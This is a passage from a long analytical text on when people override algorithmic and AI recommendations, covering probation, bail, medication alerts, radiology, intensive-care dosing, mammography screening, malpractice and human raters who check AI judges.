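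American federal probation has a policy that comes close to this. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under federal supervision, of whom 10.6% had an override. Some overrides followed written policies for particular groups, such as people convicted of sex offences, and others were at the officer's discretion:

| Type of override | Share of all people | AUC before | AUC after |
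|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Officers moved about 93% of the people in the first row to the highest level, so an AUC near 0.5 was almost inevitable. The arrest rates are better evidence. Of those moved to the highest level under the sex offence policy, 13.8% were arrested within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. The policy therefore put a group with a below-average risk of arrest for any offence in the highest category. It may have had another goal, since sexual offences are rare and very harmful, and a measure that counts all arrests equally can't show whether the policy prevented them. Even so, the result shows a risk of listing the facts that permit an override. A written rule keeps overrides consistent, so officers will repeat the same error if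 the listed fact doesn't predict the outcome.

Discretionary overrides did less damage, perhaps because officers usually moved people up by only one level. The officers' stated reasons suggest that double counting was part of the problem. They cited substance abuse, the most common reason, for a quarter of these overrides and criminal history for another tenth, but the federal tool already scores both.

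Cohen and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments that compared people with overrides to others with the same original risk level, which the AUC does not do. The two groups reoffended at about the same rate. If officers had been acting on good private information, the people they moved to a higher risk level should have reoffended more, unless the stricter supervision stopped them.

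### When an override changes the outcome

That exception is a serious problem for all these studies. An override of a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a parole officer who raises someone's risk level also changes how that person lives. They may have to report more often, take drug tests or keep a curfew. If this prevents a crime that would otherwise have happened, the person appears in the records as "high-risk" but did not reoffend, so a correct override counts as a mistake.

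Cohen and colleagues rejected this explanation for their results because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This argument doesn't work, because the two figures count the same people and the same arrests, sorted into categories in two different ways. They would be equal however much crime supervision prevented.

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels. Of those whose officers followed the tool, 62% were arrested again within three years, compared with 55% of those whose officers chose stricter supervision than it recommended. After various adjustments for differences between the groups, stricter overrides were associated with 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less reoffending. More lenient overrides made no clear difference.

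It would be easy to read this as showing that the officers knew something the tool didn't. But at least three quite different stories would produce the same 55%. In this table, the tool's estimate for everyone is 62%, and the other numbers are invented:

| What the officers did | Risk without the override | Effect of stricter supervision | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked people riskier than their scores | 70% | −15 points | 55% |
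| Picked people no different from their scores | 62% | −7 points | 55% |
| Picked people safer than their scores | 55% | None | 55% |

In the first row, the officers have valuable private information and the supervision works. In the second, they have none, and choosing people at random would work as well. In the third, they worry about the wrong people, and the extra supervision is wasted.

Assamidanov and Powell favour something like the first explanation. They argue that officers choose stricter supervision for people they expect to reoffend, so the true benefit of supervision must be even larger than the measured one. This assumes that the officers' expectations are right, which is the point in question. According to the study, Georgia assigned parolees to officers at random, which could have helped. But the main regressions compare parolees who had an override with those who did not,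 so the results still depend on how officers chose. It would have been more informative to compare everyone assigned to officers who override often with everyone assigned to officers who rarely do.

An experiment could separate the officers' ability to predict arrests from the effect of supervision. Officers would name the parolees they wanted to supervise more strictly, and the department would grant a random half of the requests. The arrest rate in the refused half would show whether the officers had spotted extra risk, and the difference between the halves would show the effect of stricter supervision. In the first story, 70% of the refused group and 55% of the granted group would be arrested again. In the third, 55% of both groups would be.

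The distinction also affects what a department should do. If stricter supervision works equally well for everyone and the officers have no private information, the department should decide how much supervision it can afford and use the tool to allocate it. If the officers are picking out people whose risk the tool underestimates, or who respond unusually well to supervision, the department should keep their overrides.

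Bail decisions avoid part of this problem, since detained defendants can't miss court or commit crimes in the city, and the comparison at equal release rates accounts for how many people each judge detains. But judges also set conditions of release. In Angelova and colleagues' study, high-skill judges were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to require money bail. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' success came from the conditions they set, and the tool might have matched those judges if its releases had come with the same conditions.

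### Who gets the blame

Judges' decisions can also change when neither they nor the tool has learned anything new. Kentucky had long told judges whether each defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk, but the risk calculation stayed the same. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that just before the law, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, and judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

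Albright found that the law increased lenient decisions by about 50%. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. For defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low-risk.

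Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes who is blamed for a mistake. A judge's error is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have behaved well if released. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

This could happen through the action threshold. Suppose a judge feels that releasing someone who reoffends is nine times as bad as requiring bail from someone who wouldn't have. The judge will then require bail whenever the risk of reoffending is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the recommendation removes half the blame for a bad release, the ratio falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%. The judge no longer requires bail from defendants whose risk is between 10% and 18%, though the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

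The Kentucky data fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may also have read the law as a statement of what the public wanted, or felt some duty to follow it. Evidence from elsewhere does suggest that outside pressure matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct changed little. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American courts described citing risk scores selectively to justify harsh decisions.

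Fear of blame could also explain why 94% of the Ontario overrides raised the risk level, since few officers get into trouble for watching someone too closely. It can't explain every override, because bail judges often release people against a tool's recommendation. In Dane County, 162 of the 232 overrides made after the judge had seen the recommendation were lenient.

A court that wants overrides to reflect private information therefore has to consider how its recommendations protect people from blame. If a judge will be blamed for releasing a defendant against the tool's advice but not for detaining one, the judge may keep quiet about a good reason for release. Recording the reason for every override would help a little, but the court would even out the blame more by reviewing a random sample of harsh decisions as carefully as it reviews lenient ones that went wrong.

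## Overrides by clinicians

Clinicians override computer advice far more often than bail judges do. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software may show an alert, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug. Most of these alerts come from simple rules rather than AI, but clinicians have been dismissing them for decades, and researchers have often checked whether the dismissals were justified.

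### Medication alerts

HealthExec's *Study* summarises research by Karen Nanji and colleagues, who reviewed 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 53%, and the researchers classed about half of those overrides as appropriate. The average hides large differences between types of alert, which appear in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies:

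| Subject of the alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drugs | 29% | 82% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were nearly always right to override allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override kidney alerts. Multiplying the two columns shows that clinicians rightly dismissed about 71% of all allergy alerts and wrongly dismissed about 69% of all kidney alerts.

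One of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding a drug alert is that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. This is strong evidence against an allergy, and it is private information if the alert doesn't take it into account. Another of the most common reasons is "will monitor", which is a plan to limit the harm if something goes wrong. It adds no information about the risk, but it makes a higher risk acceptable. It justifies an override only if somebody does the monitoring.

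The share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between studies, from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Assessors within each study mostly agreed with one another, so careless assessment is unlikely to explain the range. Differences between the alerts, or between the standards each research team wrote, are more likely explanations. Assessors used guidelines and the patient's chart to judge whether the clinician's reason was acceptable, not whether the patient came to harm. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm from the drugs, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

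*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%, and only five studies measured what happened to patients.

### What a high override rate means

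A high override rate can be the correct response to poor alerts. Suppose software issues 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concern a prescription that would harm the patient. A doctor who judges every alert correctly will override the other 950, a rate of 95%.

A second doctor, who has stopped reading the alerts, dismisses 95% of them at random. This doctor has the same override rate, and about 95% of the overrides are right because nearly all the alerts were false. Both doctors easily pass the more-than-half test, but the careful doctor stops all 50 dangerous prescriptions, while the other stops two or three. When most alerts are false, a hospital can learn very little about a doctor's skill from the share of overrides that are right. It needs to know what share of the dangerous prescriptions its doctors catch.

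*Alert fatigue* turns the first doctor into the second. The doctor loses a little time to each false alert and learns that alerts rarely matter. Training doctors to take alerts more seriously doesn't reduce the false alerts that cause the fatigue. If the hospital switched off 800 of the 950 false alerts, a quarter of the remaining alerts would be real, and reading them would be worth the doctor's time.

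The 2020 review suggests starting with alerts that clinicians usually have good reason to override, such as allergy and duplicate drug alerts. It also discusses "hard stops", which clinicians cannot simply dismiss. Based on Nanji and colleagues' figures, a hard stop on allergy alerts would mostly block reasonable prescriptions, while one on kidney alerts would mostly block mistakes. A hospital could therefore sensibly make allergy alerts easier to override and kidney alerts harder.

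### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

An alert about a drug interaction applies a known rule, whereas an AI that reads an X-ray makes a judgment that a radiologist could also make. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how radiologists use such judgments. In it, 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

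The AI used only the X-ray, so the patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, was private information. The history can greatly affect what an image means. A cloudy patch on a lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes more likely.

Seeing the history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the correct answers. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their estimates on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, but losses in some cases cancelled out gains in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure without them, but made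 confident radiologists less accurate.

Naive advice weighting would explain some of this, but Agarwal and colleagues found that two more specific mistakes fitted the data best. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same X-ray. Only the second mistake can make decisions worse, because a radiologist who merely underweights the AI's evidence still moves closer to the truth, though not far enough.

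The second mistake is double counting, which can still cause harm even when the clinician gives the AI too little weight. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's risk at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The radiologist should stay at 30%. Treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence would raise the risk to 62%, and giving that evidence half its weight would still raise it to 46%. If the threshold for a follow-up scan is 40%, either error leads to a scan that a 30% risk does not justify.

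The experiment took its correct answers from five chest specialists, counting a condition as present if their average probability was above 50%. Relying on specialists was reasonable, since no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. But they saw the clinical history as well as the X-ray, which may make the history look a little more useful than it is. Radiologists who see the same notes as the specialists are likely to agree with them more often, even where the notes are misleading.

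The possible gain from combining AI and human judgment was also modest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Given the mistakes radiologists make, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, the hospital should show them the prediction in many more cases.

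### Rejected diagnoses of ear disease

Researchers often report how accurate clinicians are when they reject an AI's diagnosis, but this number alone can't show whether the rejections did harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 photographs of the eardrum, first alone and three months later with an AI's answers. The main question was whether each photograph showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The AI answered correctly for 95 of the 100 images.

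The clinicians' first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33 (31.7%).

If there were only two possible answers, the AI would have been right in the other 71 cases, and the rejections would clearly have done harm. With three, a clinician can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. In principle, clinicians could be right in only a third of their overrides and still improve on the AI, if it was right even less often in those cases. Whether overrides help depends on how the clinicians' accuracy compares with the AI's on the rejected cases.

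Yi and colleagues do not give the AI's accuracy on those 104 cases, but their other figures show that the AI must have been right in 64 to 69 of them. The clinicians' rejections therefore did harm, leading to 31 to 36 fewer correct diagnoses than following the AI would have.

Nearly all of that harm came from the least experienced people. The same method gives a range for each group:

| Group | Rejections | Clinician right | AI right |
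|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 | 11 | 13–15 |
| Senior residents | 30 | 14 | 10–16 |
| Junior residents | 48 | 8 | More than 30 |

Overrides by the professors and senior residents helped about as often as they hurt. That is about the best one could expect, because the clinicians saw the same still image as the AI and knew nothing else about the patient. In a clinic, they could have asked about hearing loss or looked at the ear from another angle.

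Some of the remaining loss came from 33 readings in which a clinician first gave the correct diagnosis but later overrode the AI's identical diagnosis with a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to clinicians' inconsistency over the three months.

The AI still helped everyone a great deal. Junior residents' accuracy rose from 54% to 87%, and senior residents' from 65% to 94%, although no group quite matched the AI's 95%. The true benefit may be smaller, because everyone read the images without the AI first and may have learned something between the two readings. The test also excluded every image on which two specialists disagreed, so it contained few of the ambiguous cases in which an experienced clinician might be most useful.

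### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Hospitals rely on clinicians to stop an AI's worst mistakes, and the evidence that they can is strongest when the mistakes are obvious. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis and saw recommended doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors believed the recommendations came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and made them unsafe for two of the six patients. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in the blood pressure drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

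The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The share rises to 92% if we include cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then urged the doctor to change their mind, as the charge nurse in Henderson had urged Hart to follow the sepsis alert. Only two of the 38 doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation, and both were junior. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, so a hospital could protect many patients by keeping someone senior available.

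These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well doctors would do on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no other patients to attend to, and a third of the advice was bad. A real system would have to give bad advice far less often before a hospital used it, and when bad advice is rarer, a doctor's objection is less likely to be right.

A doctor in the simulation was 2.9 times as likely to stop an unsafe recommendation as a safe one, so the decision to stop has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants rejected half of the incorrect recommendations and about one in six of the correct ones, a ratio of about 3. By the odds rule, a rejection with a ratio of 3 is more likely to be right than wrong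 only if more than a quarter of the AI's recommendations are bad.

In the simulation, about 59% of the stopped recommendations were unsafe. If a real system gave unsafe advice 2% of the time and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones out of every 1,000, so about 5% of their objections would be justified. This could still be worthwhile, because a doctor who stops a safe recommendation usually prescribes another reasonable dose. The objections would do more good than harm as long as an unsafe dose is more than 17 times as harmful as a needless objection. In diagnosis, where replacing a correct answer does real damage, the same behavior would make an accurate AI's results much worse.

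### Learning that an AI is wrong

A single absurd dose is easy to spot, but an AI that is wrong in a consistent, plausible way is much harder to catch, because a doctor has to learn of the error from the results of many patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. After deciding whether to give each patient the drug, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.

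The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates:

| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
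|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the AI's labels outweighed the evidence of the patients' recoveries, but this is too harsh on the physicians in the first experiment. A typical physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A physician who began with some trust in the AI had no strong reason to abandon that trust after one session.

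The second experiment is much more damaging. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and the two groups' recovery rates would usually have been within about 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that the drug did little, yet the physicians rated it as moderately effective or better. They may have looked mainly at the patients they treated, most of whom recovered, and paid too little attention to the untreated patients, who recovered about as often.

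The AI's labels also made the error harder to discover, because doctors who follow an AI's advice closely will collect little evidence against it. The physicians treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they rarely saw what happened to such patients without the drug. In the second experiment, they left only six or seven of these 30 patients untreated.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable for physicians who knew nothing about the disease. They gave no information about whether anyone had tested the AI. On a real ward, a doctor would also know a good deal about the patients and the drug, and might become suspicious sooner.

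### An AI that gradually fails

An AI can also start out reliable and deteriorate, for example because of a faulty sensor. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this with recordings of heart sounds. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its accuracy in the study fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten.

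The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI alone. As the AI failed, they were more accurate than it was but less accurate than people who had not yet seen its answer. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked whether anything had changed. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy had not declined.

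Half of the participants had to give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Many designers recommend this step because it makes people think about the case first, but it did not help here. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That block is hard to interpret because the researchers had also mismatched the sound and picture of each heartbeat as an extra clue that something was wrong.

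Asking doctors to judge first may still be valuable because it lets the hospital detect the failure. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 75% of the time and that their errors are independent of the AI's. They will disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate in about 30% of cases, and in about 45% if its accuracy falls to 60%. A doctor who reads ten recordings will see disagreements rise from three to four or five, which is easy to put down to chance. A hospital that pools the first judgments of 50 such doctors will see disagreements rise from 150 to 225, which is too large an increase to put down to chance.

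To detect a failing AI, the hospital would have to count how often the AI disagrees with doctors' first judgments, rather than how often doctors finally override it. When doctors defer to a failing AI, overrides rise less than disagreements, so counting only overrides can hide the problem. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor AI systems for malfunctions, since they can see patterns across many patients that a busy doctor cannot.

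### Second looks at mammograms

The largest body of evidence from everyday practice comes from breast cancer screening in Germany, where the AI prompts radiologists to reconsider only a small number of cases. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women between 2021 and 2023, with two radiologists reading each woman's images independently. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two used software with an AI called Vara. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes Vara.

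The software marked more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these images without help. The software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider only if the radiologist had found nothing wrong.

Radiologists saw this prompt in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. These second looks led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 diagnoses of cancer, though the other radiologist might have caught some of the cancers anyway. About 38% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women the programme recalled.

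The radiologists overrode the prompt in the remaining 1,156 examinations, and nobody yet knows how often they were right. This is another case of selective labels, because women who aren't recalled don't get biopsies. About 19% of these examinations, or about 219, would also have involved cancer if the radiologists had accepted prompts at random, and far fewer if they had judged well. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, which should show how many later developed cancer.

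Much more is known about overrides in the other direction, where radiologists recall women whose images the AI had marked as normal. They recalled 1,905 such women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is about 94 unnecessary recalls for every cancer, compared with about six among women screened without the AI. The overrides were therefore worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall. Some people would accept that ratio, since a recall usually means a few anxious days and a missed cancer can be fatal, but a programme could probably find more cancers by putting the same effort elsewhere.

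Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had looked at the images the AI marked as normal. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher than that of women screened without the AI. Leaving the "normal" images to the software would have reduced this advantage only to 16.7%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than without the AI. The study was not a randomised trial, and some radiologists chose to use the AI mainly for the easy cases. The adjustments address this, but other differences between the groups may remain.

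Prompting radiologists does not always help. Earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms increased recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. The German system works better at least partly because its prompts are rare and often right, so radiologists have good reason to take them seriously, unlike doctors who see frequent allergy alerts.

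### Malpractice and the doctor who disagrees

A doctor who overrides an AI may also worry about being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes experiments with mock juries. In one invented case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, the missed finding was lung cancer, and 78.7% did. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem.

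Jurors can reasonably treat an AI's warning as some evidence that a careful radiologist would have looked again, but they can easily give it too much weight. When a condition is rare, even an accurate AI's flags can be mostly false alarms, so a radiologist who rejects one will often be right. Jurors see only the overrides that went badly, because correct rejections don't harm the patient and so never reach a court. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them less likely to rule against the radiologist, which suggests that some had assumed the AI was hardly ever wrong.

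The fear of a lawsuit can change how high a risk must be before a doctor acts, as blame may have done for judges in Kentucky. If a radiologist considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan, they should order the scan when the risk of cancer exceeds 5%. If ignoring an AI's flag doubles the personal consequences of a miss, that threshold falls to about 2.6%. A patient whose risk the radiologist puts at 4% after taking the flag into account now gets a scan because the AI flagged the image. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, told Axios that he was concerned about this kind of "defensive medicine".

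The opposite distortion may be more dangerous. If juries are more forgiving when a doctor agreed with an AI that found nothing, the doctor faces milder personal consequences for missing a cancer. If those consequences fall by half, the doctor's threshold for overriding the AI rises to about 9.5%. A radiologist who has noticed something that puts the risk of cancer at 7% would then send the patient home, even though this private information justifies an override.

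What the AI advised may also affect how people assign blame. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes a randomised experiment about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The experiment varied whether the AI had recommended a standard or an unusual dose, and whether the physician had followed the recommendation. The difference between standard and unusual advice matters for overrides because a doctor with unusual information about a patient will often want to depart from the standard treatment. If both the AI and the guidelines recommend that treatment, the doctor has to depart from both.

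The American Medical Association wants laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected doctors who followed bad AI advice but not those who reasonably rejected good advice, it would give doctors another reason to defer to the AI. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. That would be a better incentive because it applies whether or not the doctor ends up agreeing with the AI, but many radiologists don't have time to double-check.

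## Human checks on the outputs of AI models

AI companies pay people to judge whether a model's answer is correct, whether a chatbot was honest with a user, or whether an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) did something unsafe. The companies use these judgments to train and monitor their models. A second AI can often judge the same material faster and more accurately, so a company has to decide when a human rater should overrule it. The rater and the AI judge usually read the same text, much as a radiologist and an AI may read the same mammogram. The rater therefore usually lacks the kind of extra information a nurse has after seeing a catheter that the AI doesn't know about.

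### Fact-checking with an AI's help

Rishub Jain helped lead three linked studies of what human raters can add. The first, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), asked online raters to check 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. An AI fact-checker also searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

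The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the raters' majority verdict was correct for 80.6%. Jain and colleagues raised accuracy to 89.3% by using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority verdict otherwise. They used the raters' verdict for 280 sentences, on which it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. They chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

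They then tested nine ways of helping raters with the 280 difficult sentences. The table shows individual raters' accuracy, which is lower than that of a majority vote. The 45% follows from the other figures in the last row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
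| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts tended to adopt them, right or wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. If these rates held on other sentences, showing only the evidence would make raters more accurate when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and showing the verdict would be better above that. Above about 76%, following the AI's verdict would be more accurate still.

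In a further round, raters who saw the evidence raised the accuracy of the routed system to 91.3%. Some of them had done the task before, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, the routed system reached 90.3% accuracy with more experienced raters who had no help. Showing raters the evidence in that round made no detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

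### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

Routing helped much less on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 1,586 items that included science questions, logic puzzles, long reading passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the 952 items set aside for testing, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

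The raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The best routing rule reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four answers. A study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues had also looked for tasks on which AI does much better than ordinary people, which limited what the raters could add.

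Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, instead looked for tasks that were still difficult for AI. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether a model's report to its manager was deceptive. Three raters judged each item without help, and the researchers compared their most common answer with the answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

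In Shi and colleagues' data, the human answer was right and the AI's was wrong on 12.7% of items, a share they call the *opportunity*. The reverse was true on 15.5% of items, which they call the *risk*. On the 28.2% of items where exactly one side was right, the humans were therefore right about 45% of the time. Always siding with the humans would have corrected about 500 AI errors and introduced about 610 new ones, reducing accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%.

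A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either side had it. It would reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. A real router sends some share *a* of the opportunity to the humans, along with some share *b* of the risk. Its accuracy, in percent, is

65.3 + 12.7*a* − 15.5*b*

| Share of the opportunity sent to humans | Share of the risk sent to humans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
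| 50% | 50% | 63.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 78.0% |

Beating the AI requires *a* to be more than 1.22 times *b*. By the odds rule, the router therefore needs a signal that is at least 1.22 times as common when only the humans are right as when only the AI is right. In Xu and colleagues' study, where the AI was much further ahead of the humans, the ratio would have to be about 3.

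The tested routers rarely did much better than this minimum. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the humans or the AI alone, whichever was better. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which will be better at a given task. When the researchers pooled all the test items, one simple rule, which compared the level of agreement among the three raters with the consistency of the model's answers, beat the AI alone by about 0.9 points, while a perfect router would have gained about 12.

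Rules fitted to past cases did no better than this simple comparison, which was not fitted. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the AI, one fitted rule never chose the humans, so it corrected none of the 418 errors they could have corrected. Another chose them for only 54 of 3,163 items and corrected 15 errors. The simple comparison corrected 86.

### Why calibrated confidence can fail to find errors

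Routers usually use the AI's confidence to decide which answers to send to a human, and developers often try to improve that confidence by calibrating it. But a model that reports the same confidence in every answer can be calibrated and still give a router no basis for choosing between answers. The router needs confidence scores with a high AUC, which means they are generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

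Current models give only a moderate signal of this kind. In Shi and colleagues' study, the AUC of the model's stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a similar AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. That loss became negligible only at an AUC of 0.95 or more.

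Recalibration doesn't solve this problem, because the usual methods keep the answers in the same order, so they hardly change the AUC. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the methods that best separated right answers from wrong ones were not the best calibrated. Calibration on a mixture of tasks can also hide errors within each task. After Shi and colleagues recalibrated their models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points across all tasks together, but 14 to 18 points within a single task.

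Even a signal that found the AI's errors would not be enough, because the humans also have to do better on those items. This explains much of the difference between the first two studies:

| Study | AI, all items | AI, low-confidence items | Humans, all items | Humans, low-confidence items |
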